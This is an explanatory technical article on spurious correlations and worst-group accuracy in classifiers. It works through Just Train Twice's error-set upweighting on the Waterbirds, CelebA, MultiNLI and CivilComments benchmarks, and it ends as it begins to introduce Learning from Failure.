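# Improving minority-group accuracy without group labels by upweighting a first model's errors

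## Why models with high average accuracy fail small groups

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of bird or online comments into toxic and harmless. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on thousands of labelled examples, and they judge it by its accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. A network may score above 95% overall and still get much of a small group wrong, because it relies on a correlation that holds for most of the training data but not for that group. Several methods try to fix this without requiring anyone to label the groups. They train a first model, treat the examples it gets wrong as likely members of such groups, and give those examples more weight when training a second model.

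Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs, pasted them onto backgrounds from another, and labelled each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear against a forest. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on using generated data to counter such correlations, gives the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

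A model that ignores the bird and uses only the background would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. Labeling every image a landbird would score only 76.8%, so the background is an excellent cue when judged by average accuracy. Learning what a waterbird looks like can add at most five percentage points.

The background here is a *spurious attribute*, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird is the *core feature*, which does determine the label. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute value, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The correlation holds in the majority groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but not in the minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

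Standard training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that says how far off the model's output is on one example:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Every example counts equally, which means that the 56 waterbirds on land together make up 1.2% of what ERM is minimizing. To see what happens to them one needs a different score. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. In the form that Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use, with $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the label and $a$ for the attribute, it is

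$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{y,\,a}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid y, a\big)$$

The background-only model scores zero on the worst group. Real networks do better, but not by as much as their average accuracy suggests. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network at the time, on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. If that group is the waterbirds on land, misclassifying two in five of them lowers the average by less than half a point.

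A model's average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that there are enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the four group accuracies by their training proportions before averaging. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports an ERM model with 99.7% accuracy on landbirds on land, 77.8% on landbirds on water, 57.3% on waterbirds on land and 93.6% on waterbirds on water, and an overall accuracy of 85.8%. Weighting the four group accuracies by the training proportions gives an average of 97.0%.

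Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it counts how many members of a group the model classifies correctly but not how many of the model's positive predictions are wrong. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. This would matter a good deal in reading chest X-rays, for example.

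### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur alongside Waterbirds. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task is to predict whether the person is blond. The spurious attribute is gender, since the training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Because of how crowdworkers produced the data, words such as "never" and "nobody" appear far more often in the contradictions.

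*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection, includes a version of CivilComments in which the task is to predict whether a comment on an online article is toxic. The spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Classifiers can learn to treat such a mention alone as a sign of toxicity.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) counts the groups in all four datasets. Its table swaps the two bird labels for Waterbirds, so the 3,498 images it lists as waterbirds are landbirds.

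| Benchmark | Label | Examples by attribute | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | Land: 3,498 | Water: 184 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | Land: 56 | Water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | Blond | Women: 22,880 | Men: 1,387 |
| CelebA | Not blond | Women: 71,629 | Men: 66,874 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | No negation: 57,498 | Negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | No negation: 67,376 | Negation: 1,521 |
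| MultiNLI | Neutral | No negation: 66,630 | Negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic | Identity: 90,337 | No identity: 148,186 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | Identity: 17,784 | No identity: 12,731 |

Waterbirds is the only one of these datasets in which the attribute nearly determines the label, so its arithmetic does not carry over to the others. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model given only gender would do best by always predicting "not blond". Comments that mention an identity are about twice as likely to be toxic as those that don't, but 84% of them are still harmless. In MultiNLI, 76% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only about one pair in fourteen has such a word. In these three datasets, the attribute helps predict the label, but the model must rely mostly on other information, and rare labels are a large part of the problem.

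A group called a "minority" can be large. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) classes non-blond women in CelebA as a minority group because they go against the link between women and blond hair, though they are the largest of the four groups. The CivilComments groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. The usual evaluation takes the worst accuracy among 16 groups, toxic and non-toxic for each identity, while the table uses four coarser groups.

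### Group DRO as the reference

If the group of every training example is known, there is a direct remedy. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land now count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, and if their loss is the highest, it alone determines the objective. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the group used in that step.

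Switching the objective to group DRO did little on its own. A large network can fit its whole training set, which brings every group's training loss near zero and leaves group DRO nothing to correct. Trained that way on CelebA, it reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as ERM. It needed strong regularization, either a penalty on large parameters or very early stopping, to keep the network from memorizing the rare examples. With a strong penalty, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8% under the same penalty.

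Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler method, sampling each group equally often. This gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far behind group DRO, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly worse than ERM. Giving the right examples more weight can therefore fail even when the group labels are perfect, and methods that have to guess the groups could fail in the same way.

Liu and colleagues describe the two ends of the scale as follows, using results for image and language models from 2021 and earlier.

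| Benchmark | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Group DRO is the reference for methods without group labels because it uses those labels. The gap between the two worst-group columns is roughly how much accuracy a method without them could recover, which is why Liu and colleagues call group DRO an "oracle".

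Neither the group DRO oracle nor the ERM baseline is a fixed reference point, though. A method that retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced data scores 92.1% on Waterbirds in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026), against 90.7% for group DRO, so group DRO is not a true upper limit. The ERM baseline varies more. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in one of the experiments above, 72.6% in another, and 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues, who searched widely over training settings and picked the best by worst-group accuracy. A claim to have closed most of the gap therefore depends heavily on which ERM model is used as the baseline.

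### Simplicity bias and early mistakes

Without group labels, a method has to identify minority examples some other way, usually by relying on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is enough except for polar bears. Shape would almost always work but requires a more complicated rule, so networks tend to learn the colour rule.

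In one experiment, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect.

That was an extreme result on artificial data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the same task, kept the top-ranked components of what the networks had learned, and found networks whose predictions do depend on the vehicle. The preference for the shortcut also need not last. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a kind of compression, in which a more complex rule is favored only if it shortens the description of the data enough to offset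 its added complexity. On this account, a network moves from the shortcut to more complex features as the training set grows.

For finding minority examples, what matters is the order of learning. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and every few epochs (passes through the training data) showed it the bird and the background separately. Its response to the background settled much sooner. They also prove a version of this for an idealized network. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of majority examples, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. If

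$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

then there is a stretch at the start of training in which every majority example has a loss below $\log 2$ and every minority example a loss above it, judging by the network's expected output over random starting points. The value $\log 2$ is the loss of a model that gives both classes even odds, so the minority examples are those on which the model leans the wrong way. With $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the background has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird.

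Having few minority examples also slows training, regardless of which feature is simpler. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into a majority part and a much smaller minority part, and shows that for nearly all possible parameters, a training step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority part. Training therefore first approaches a solution that fits only the majority. In an image task with about 3% minority examples, moving from that solution to one that fits both groups took 469 more epochs, although the two sets of parameters differed by only 0.6% in size.

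If a young model mostly follows the spurious attribute, its mistakes should be mostly minority examples. Garg and colleagues put a number on this. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose attribute matches the label, and suppose the first model's prediction follows the attribute except for a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, equally often in all groups. Then the minority's share of the mistakes is

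$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the first model's errors, about 14 times their 5% share of the data. On Waterbirds that would be about 235 minority images and 91 majority ones. The minority share of the errors drops to half at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and to under a third at $\epsilon = 0.10$, because even a small error rate on a very large group produces many errors. Just Train Twice, the simplest method built on this idea, uses the first model's errors without filtering them. The reasoning fails at the first step on datasets where the core feature is the easier one to learn.

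The usefulness of the first model's errors also depends on when training stops. After one epoch on Waterbirds, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified only 7.1% of the training examples in its worst group. By the end of training it classified all of them correctly, so no errors remained to help identify that group. Kumar points out that choosing when to stop usually relies on held-out data with group labels.

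### Three label budgets

"Without group labels" can mean more than one thing, and comparisons are misleading when the methods use different amounts of group information. Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings.

Group DRO needs group labels on both the training data and the validation data, the held-out examples that developers use to choose between trained models. This is the most expensive labeling requirement. For CelebA it means 162,770 annotations, and for CivilComments annotators must mark every identity that each comment mentions.

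In the middle setting, only the validation data has group labels. Most methods that use a first model's errors belong here, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the realistic case. Some methods use these labels only to choose hyperparameters such as the stopping point. Others, including the one Jo and colleagues propose, also compute training weights from the labels, so they rely on them more heavily.

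How much the middle budget helps depends on the dataset. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, a quarter as many as the training set, but it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, because its backgrounds are split evenly between land and water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in practice a validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder and noisier. CelebA's validation set is closer to that case, with 182 blond men among 19,867 images.

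The last setting has no group labels anywhere, and Yang and colleagues consider it the hardest and most realistic. Without labels, developers can't compute worst-group accuracy during development, so they have to use some other score to choose the stopping point, the extra weight and everything else. Idrissi and colleagues, whose comparison included Just Train Twice, found that group labels matter more for these choices than for training.

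## The basic procedure: Just Train Twice and what its error set contains

Liu and colleagues designed Just Train Twice (JTT) for settings where only the validation data has group labels. It trains a network in two stages and adds two hyperparameters to standard training.

### The algorithm

The developer chooses a number of epochs $T$ and an upweight factor $\lambda$, and then:

1. trains a first model with ERM for $T$ epochs;
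2. runs this model on every training example and collects the ones it misclassifies, which form the error set $E$;
3. builds a new training set that contains each member of $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once;
4. trains a final model on the new set, again with ERM, and throws the first model away.

With $f_1$ for the first model, the error set is

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : f_1(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

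and the final model's parameters $\theta$ minimize

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This objective doesn't use group labels. It counts each example the first model misclassified $\lambda$ times, no matter how narrow the miss, and every other example once. The error set stays fixed throughout the second stage, and Liu and colleagues found that recomputing it every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy. Setting $\lambda = 1$ recovers ERM, so with a large enough validation set the tuned method should do no worse than ERM.

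Training of the first model has to stop while the model still makes mistakes. On Waterbirds, stopping between 40 and 60 epochs worked well, but stopping much earlier or later did not. Liu and colleagues chose the following values by trying several and keeping those that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Benchmark | First model, epochs ($T$) | Upweight factor ($\lambda$) | Final model, maximum epochs |
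|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Training on Waterbirds for 60 epochs processes about 288,000 images, less than twice the roughly 163,000 processed in one epoch on CelebA, because Waterbirds is a much smaller dataset.

Both stages use the same kind of network and mostly the same settings. On the two image datasets, the search picked the lowest learning rate and the strongest penalty on large parameters that Liu and colleagues tried, but it picked the weakest penalty for their ERM baseline. The first model is therefore more restricted than the ERM baseline in the results. On the two text datasets, the search could also pick a different optimizer for each stage. It picked plain stochastic gradient descent for the first model and AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, for the final one,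 and this choice matters on CivilComments.

In the code that Liu and colleagues released, the sample commands for Waterbirds train the first model for 300 epochs and then take the error set from epoch 60. One first-stage run can therefore supply error sets for several values of $T$, but each combination of $T$ and $\lambda$ still needs its own second stage. The sample command for MultiNLI uses an upweighting factor of 4, while the paper uses 6, so anyone repeating that experiment has to change it.

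### Results on the four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, group DRO, and Learning from Failure, a 2020 method that trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one. They used a ResNet-50 for the images and BERT, then a standard language model, for the text, and tuned every method by worst-group validation accuracy. Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. The last column gives JTT's gain over ERM as a share of group DRO's gain.

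| Benchmark | ERM | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 95% |

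JTT improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, by an average of 16.2 percentage points, and also beat Learning from Failure on all four. Liu and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings says that JTT closes 85% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. A later version says 75%, which is the figure to use because it is the mean of the last column.

The values behind that mean vary widely, and the highest, from CivilComments, is the least reliable. Group DRO can't handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four coarse groups and scored it on the 16 that the benchmark uses. This makes it a weaker reference there than on the other datasets. They also note that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

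But JTT lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ERM, and by 7.6 points on CelebA. Group DRO lowered it by 2.8 points on average. JTT also takes longer to train, because the copies make each second-stage epoch longer. According to Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, it needs five to six times as much training as ERM, before any tuning. On Waterbirds it took Garg and colleagues 567 minutes on one H100 GPU, the longest of the seven methods they timed.

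The Waterbirds result has replicated better than the others. Idrissi and colleagues reran JTT and got 85.6% on Waterbirds, but only 67.5% on MultiNLI and 75.6% on CelebA (with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs). Their ERM baselines were also much stronger than the original paper's, and JTT clearly beat them only on CivilComments. JTT's gains also depend on group labels in the validation set. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), JTT tuned by overall validation accuracy improved on ERM for only one dataset, a simple one of handwritten digits.

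### Precision, recall and enrichment

JTT rests on the assumption that the error set contains the right examples. To check this, Liu and colleagues took the group labels that they had withheld from training and counted which groups the errors came from. For a group $g$ in a training set of $n$ examples, they used three measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap g|}{|g|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap g|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{enrichment} = \frac{|E \cap g| \,/\, |E|}{|g| \,/\, n}$$

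Recall is the fraction of the group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the fraction of the error set that comes from the group. Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the training data. A value of 1 means that the first model's errors identify the group no better than a random draw from the training data would.

Rearranging the last formula gives

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{recall}}{|E| \,/\, n}$$

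so enrichment is also the first model's error rate on the group divided by its error rate overall. It therefore has a ceiling. If the first model gets 30% of the training data wrong, no group can have an enrichment above 3.3, even if the model misses every one of its members.

The next table gives the three measures for each dataset's worst group, the group on which the ERM baseline had the lowest test accuracy.

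| Benchmark | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 |

Recall is high, averaging 86.4%, so the second stage repeats most of the worst group, but precision is low. Even on Waterbirds, where the worst group is waterbirds on land, four out of five images in the error set come from other groups. On MultiNLI, nearly 98% of the error set does.

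JTT also closed the smallest part of the gap on MultiNLI, probably because the error set was large and came mostly from other groups. The worst group has 1,992 sentence pairs. If 67.1% of them make up 2.2% of the error set, the error set has about 61,000 members, or some 30% of the training data. Repeating all of those six times raises the worst group's share of the training examples only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. The most common errors, at about 38% of the error set, are contradictions without a negation word. A model relying on negation words as a shortcut would miss these, but contradictions of this kind already make up more than a quarter of the training data.

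### A worked example: Waterbirds

Liu and colleagues report rates for Waterbirds that can be converted to approximate counts. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and the error set contains 87.5% of them, or 49 images. These make up 19.1% of the error set, so the error set has about 257 images. The reported enrichments of the other three groups are 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. Multiplying each enrichment by the group's share of the training data and by 257 gives the rest of the table. For landbirds on water, this is 6.97 × (184 / 4,795) × 257, or about 69.

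| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share misclassified | Second stage, with copies | Share of second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 3,894 | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 38% | 7,015 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% | 4,907 | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 14,521 | 48% |

With an upweight factor of 100, the 49 waterbirds on land that the first model missed appear 100 times each in the second stage and the other seven appear once, for a total of 4,907. The final model trains on about 30,300 images per epoch instead of 4,795, in line with the five- to sixfold increase in training. A batch of 64 images then contains about ten waterbirds on land on average, compared with fewer than one in ordinary training.

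After the repetition, the final model gains little from using the background. In the original data the background matches the bird 95% of the time. In the second stage it matches 61% of the time, and waterbirds outnumber landbirds on both backgrounds, by 14,521 to 7,015 on water and by 4,907 to 3,894 on land. A model that used only the background would therefore do best by always predicting "waterbird". That would be right for 64% of the images, and the final model can exceed this only by using features of the bird itself.

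But the groups are far from balanced, since the largest share goes to waterbirds on water, a majority group. The copies also add no new pictures, so the final model still has only 56 different pictures of a waterbird on land to learn from. It needs the strong penalty on large parameters to avoid memorizing them.

### Why fewer than half of the errors are minority examples

The error set contains 49 + 69 = 118 minority images, or about 46% of the total. Garg and colleagues' formula predicts 72% for a dataset like Waterbirds. Its derivation shows where the difference comes from.

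The first model misclassifies a majority example when it does not follow the attribute, which happens with probability $\epsilon$, and a minority example when it does, which happens with probability $1-\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule, the minority share of the errors is the probability of a minority error divided by the probability of any error.

The derivation thus uses a single number, $\epsilon$, for two different error rates. Replacing it with separate rates, $e_{\text{maj}}$ for the majority and $e_{\text{min}}$ for the minority, gives a version that holds for any first model, with $\rho$ still the share of examples whose attribute matches the label:

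$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{e_{\text{min}}(1-\rho)}{e_{\text{maj}}\,\rho + e_{\text{min}}(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, error rates of 2% on the majority and 98% on the minority give the predicted 72%. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassifies 140 of the 4,555 majority images, so $e_{\text{maj}}$ is 3.1%. But $e_{\text{min}}$ is 49%, rather than the 96.9% it would be if the model simply followed the background, because the model already classifies more than half of the landbirds on water correctly. Error rates of 3.1% and 49% give the observed 46%.

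The pattern of errors across the four groups suggests that class frequency influences the model as well as the background. Landbirds make up 77% of the training set, and a model early in training tends to predict the more common class. For landbirds on land, the background and class frequency both favour the correct label, and the model misclassifies almost none. For waterbirds on land, both favour the wrong label, and it misclassifies 88%. In the other two groups, one favours the correct label and the other favours the wrong one, and the error rates fall in between. Liu and colleagues also hypothesise that class frequency explains why so many waterbirds on water are in the error set, even though the background should help the model classify them.

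Class frequency strongly affects the error set. Of the 140 majority errors, 136 are waterbirds. If the first model had misclassified waterbirds on water at the same rate as landbirds on land, the error set would have contained only about five majority images, and the minority share would have been about 96%. About 95% of the misclassified landbirds are minority images, compared with 26% of the misclassified waterbirds.

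Garg and colleagues warn that when one class is much larger than the other and mostly easy, even a small error rate on it can produce more errors than there are minority examples. On Waterbirds, the excess errors come from the smaller class instead, but in both cases class imbalance makes misclassification a weaker sign of minority-group membership.

It is less clear whether a low minority share in the error set does any harm. Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision, because upweighting a majority image does little damage, while a missed minority image stays underweighted. Kumar's detector, which flags images whose predicted class changes under blurring, finds 70% of the Waterbirds minority with 37% precision. JTT's error set has lower minority recall (49%) and higher precision (46%), yet JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.8% for Kumar's method.

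This isn't strong evidence against Kumar's argument, because the two experiments started from very different ERM baselines and Kumar reports a single run. JTT's error set also contains more of the smallest group, with 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land compared with 39. Recall on that group may matter more for worst-group accuracy than recall on the minority as a whole.

### When the error set is mostly one class

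On CelebA, most of the error set comes from the rare class, blond people. The same arithmetic as for Waterbirds gives an error set of about 14,000 photographs. Blond men make up 9% of it and blond women 76%, although blond women are a majority group for whom the correlation between gender and hair color holds. After one epoch, the first model misclassifies nearly all of the blond men and almost half of the blond women. It has learned something about gender, but its main problem is that it still predicts "blond" too rarely.

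Most of the remaining errors are probably non-blond women, whom a model relying on gender would tend to classify as blond. Liu and colleagues' table shows the opposite, with an enrichment of 0.32 for non-blond men and 0.01 for non-blond women. Those two values look swapped, because the ERM baseline is more accurate on the men than on the women, and the four groups' shares add up to 100% only if the values are exchanged.

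Yang, Gan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CelebA by measuring how strongly the split into errors and non-errors is associated with each of the dataset's annotated attributes. They used Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. JTT's split was more strongly associated with hair colour than with gender. Their own method, SPARE, clusters a network's outputs after an epoch or two of training, and its groups were more strongly associated with gender.

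Repeating the error set 50 times raises the share of blond people in the training data from 15% to about 72%. This may explain much of JTT's loss of average accuracy on CelebA, since a model trained on mostly blond people will tend to predict blond hair too often when 85% of people aren't blond.

CivilComments is the extreme case. Liu and colleagues report enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58 for its eight toxic groups and between 0.03 and 0.09 for its eight non-toxic groups, so which identity a comment mentions makes almost no difference.

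These values are close to what would result if the error set were exactly the toxic class. Idrissi and colleagues count 30,515 toxic comments among the 269,038 in the training set, or 11.3%. An error set of exactly those comments would give every toxic group an enrichment of 1 / 0.113, or about 8.8. The actual error set is nearly the same size, at about 30,400 comments. It contains 96% to 97% of each toxic group and at most about 1% of each non-toxic one, so the first model still classified almost every comment as non-toxic.

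The choice of optimizer probably explains this. Plain stochastic gradient descent trains BERT slowly, and two epochs seem to have been enough for the first model to learn little more than that most comments are harmless. Liu and colleagues selected this model by search because it led to the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, not because they intended it to learn so little.

With an upweight factor of 6, the share of toxic comments in the second stage rises from 11% to about 42%, assuming that the first model missed toxic comments that mention no identity at the same rate as those that do. A factor of 7.8 would balance the classes exactly, but the largest value tried on the text datasets was 6. On CivilComments, then, JTT is an indirect way of balancing the classes. Idrissi and colleagues got 67.5% worst-group accuracy by training on class-balanced batches with no first model,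 compared with 67.8% for JTT.

This kind of balancing does not reduce the spurious correlation. About 58% of the toxic comments and 38% of the harmless ones mention an identity, and repeating nearly the whole toxic class leaves both figures where they were. Balancing helps because the ERM baseline's main weakness was that it missed toxic comments in general. Its accuracy was between 57% and 75% on the eight toxic groups and between 75% and 96% on the non-toxic ones. Its worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, and a model that treated any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity would have done well on that group.

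### Which errors the second stage needs

Much of the error set comes from majority groups, but removing those examples can make JTT worse. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds error set, so that each appeared only once in the second stage, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

The counts in the worked example may explain the drop. Without the extra copies of misclassified waterbirds on water, the second stage has 1,057 waterbirds and 7,015 landbirds on water, and 4,907 waterbirds and 3,894 landbirds on land. The background is informative again, but water now suggests a landbird. Repeating the misclassified waterbirds on water offsets the copies of landbirds on water. A smaller upweight factor might also have restored the balance, but Liu and colleagues kept the factor they had tuned for the full error set, which they note could account for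 some of the drop.

Using the true group labels to upweight all minority examples, and only those, gave 75.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. Both results are better than ERM but well below JTT. Part of the problem on CelebA is that the definition of a minority includes the 71,629 non-blond women, who are already the largest group, so blond men make up only 2% of the upweighted examples. A perfect detector of examples that go against the correlation would therefore be a poor replacement for JTT's error set, at least if the second stage gave all of them the same weight.

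Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which images the first model gets wrong, or only how many from each group. They swapped each image in the Waterbirds error set for a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, to 86%, and they conclude that the group composition matters rather than the particular examples. For waterbirds on land, though, the swap could change very little, because the error set already holds 49 of the 56 images and any other selection of 49 would share at least 42 with it. The result is stronger evidence about the other groups, where there were many images to choose from.

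In a variant of this experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the majority images in the error set with random majority images, without keeping the two majority groups separate, and worst-group accuracy fell significantly. A random draw changes the mix of classes. The 140 majority images in the original error set are nearly all waterbirds, while 140 random ones would include about 108 landbirds. Waterbirds would then make up about 30% of the second stage instead of 64%. This result is consistent with the first if worst-group accuracy depends on the number of examples from each of the four groups.

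A better way of finding minority examples seems to help more on some datasets than on others. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, kept the upsampling step and compared groups inferred from an ERM model with groups from their own method, which looks for an attribute whose link to the label differs between two sets of data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 83.8% with the ERM groups and 84.1% with theirs, a difference well within the variation between runs. On CelebA, where the error set contains many blond women, it rose from 81.5% to 87.2%.

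## Training a first model to be biased: Learning from Failure

Just Train Twice can upweight only the minority examples that its first model gets wrong, and that model gets fewer of them wrong as it learns more about the core feature. One remedy is to deliberately train the first model to follow the spurious attribute as closely as possible. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) does this by changing the first model's loss, and trains the final model alongside it.

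### Harmful and harmless correlations

Nam and colleagues first looked at when a spurious correlation does harm. They used datasets in which every image has two attributes, either of which can serve as the label. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually appears in its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each of ten kinds of object usually comes with its own kind of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. In both, 99% of the training images followed the pattern. In the test sets, every combination of the two attributes was equally common.

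| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Accuracy after training on correlated data | Accuracy after training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation between digit and colour lowers accuracy by 46 points when the network has to classify the digit, but not at all when it has to classify the colour. Nam and colleagues call the first kind of correlation "malignant" and the second "benign". They argue that a correlation does harm only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. However, they have no independent measure of ease, and infer it from which correlations did harm. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues wrote in *Signal Is Harder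 to Learn than Bias* (2023) that the field still lacked a theoretical definition of ease of learning.

The training losses also differ. When the correlation is harmful, the loss on majority examples quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples first rises and then falls. When the correlation is harmless, the two loss curves are almost indistinguishable. A high loss early in training therefore identifies minority examples only when the correlation is harmful.

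Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, found the same asymmetry in medical images. They took most of their pneumonia cases from one collection of X-rays and most of their healthy cases from another. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly picked up the image's source, but a network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

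### A loss that favours easy examples

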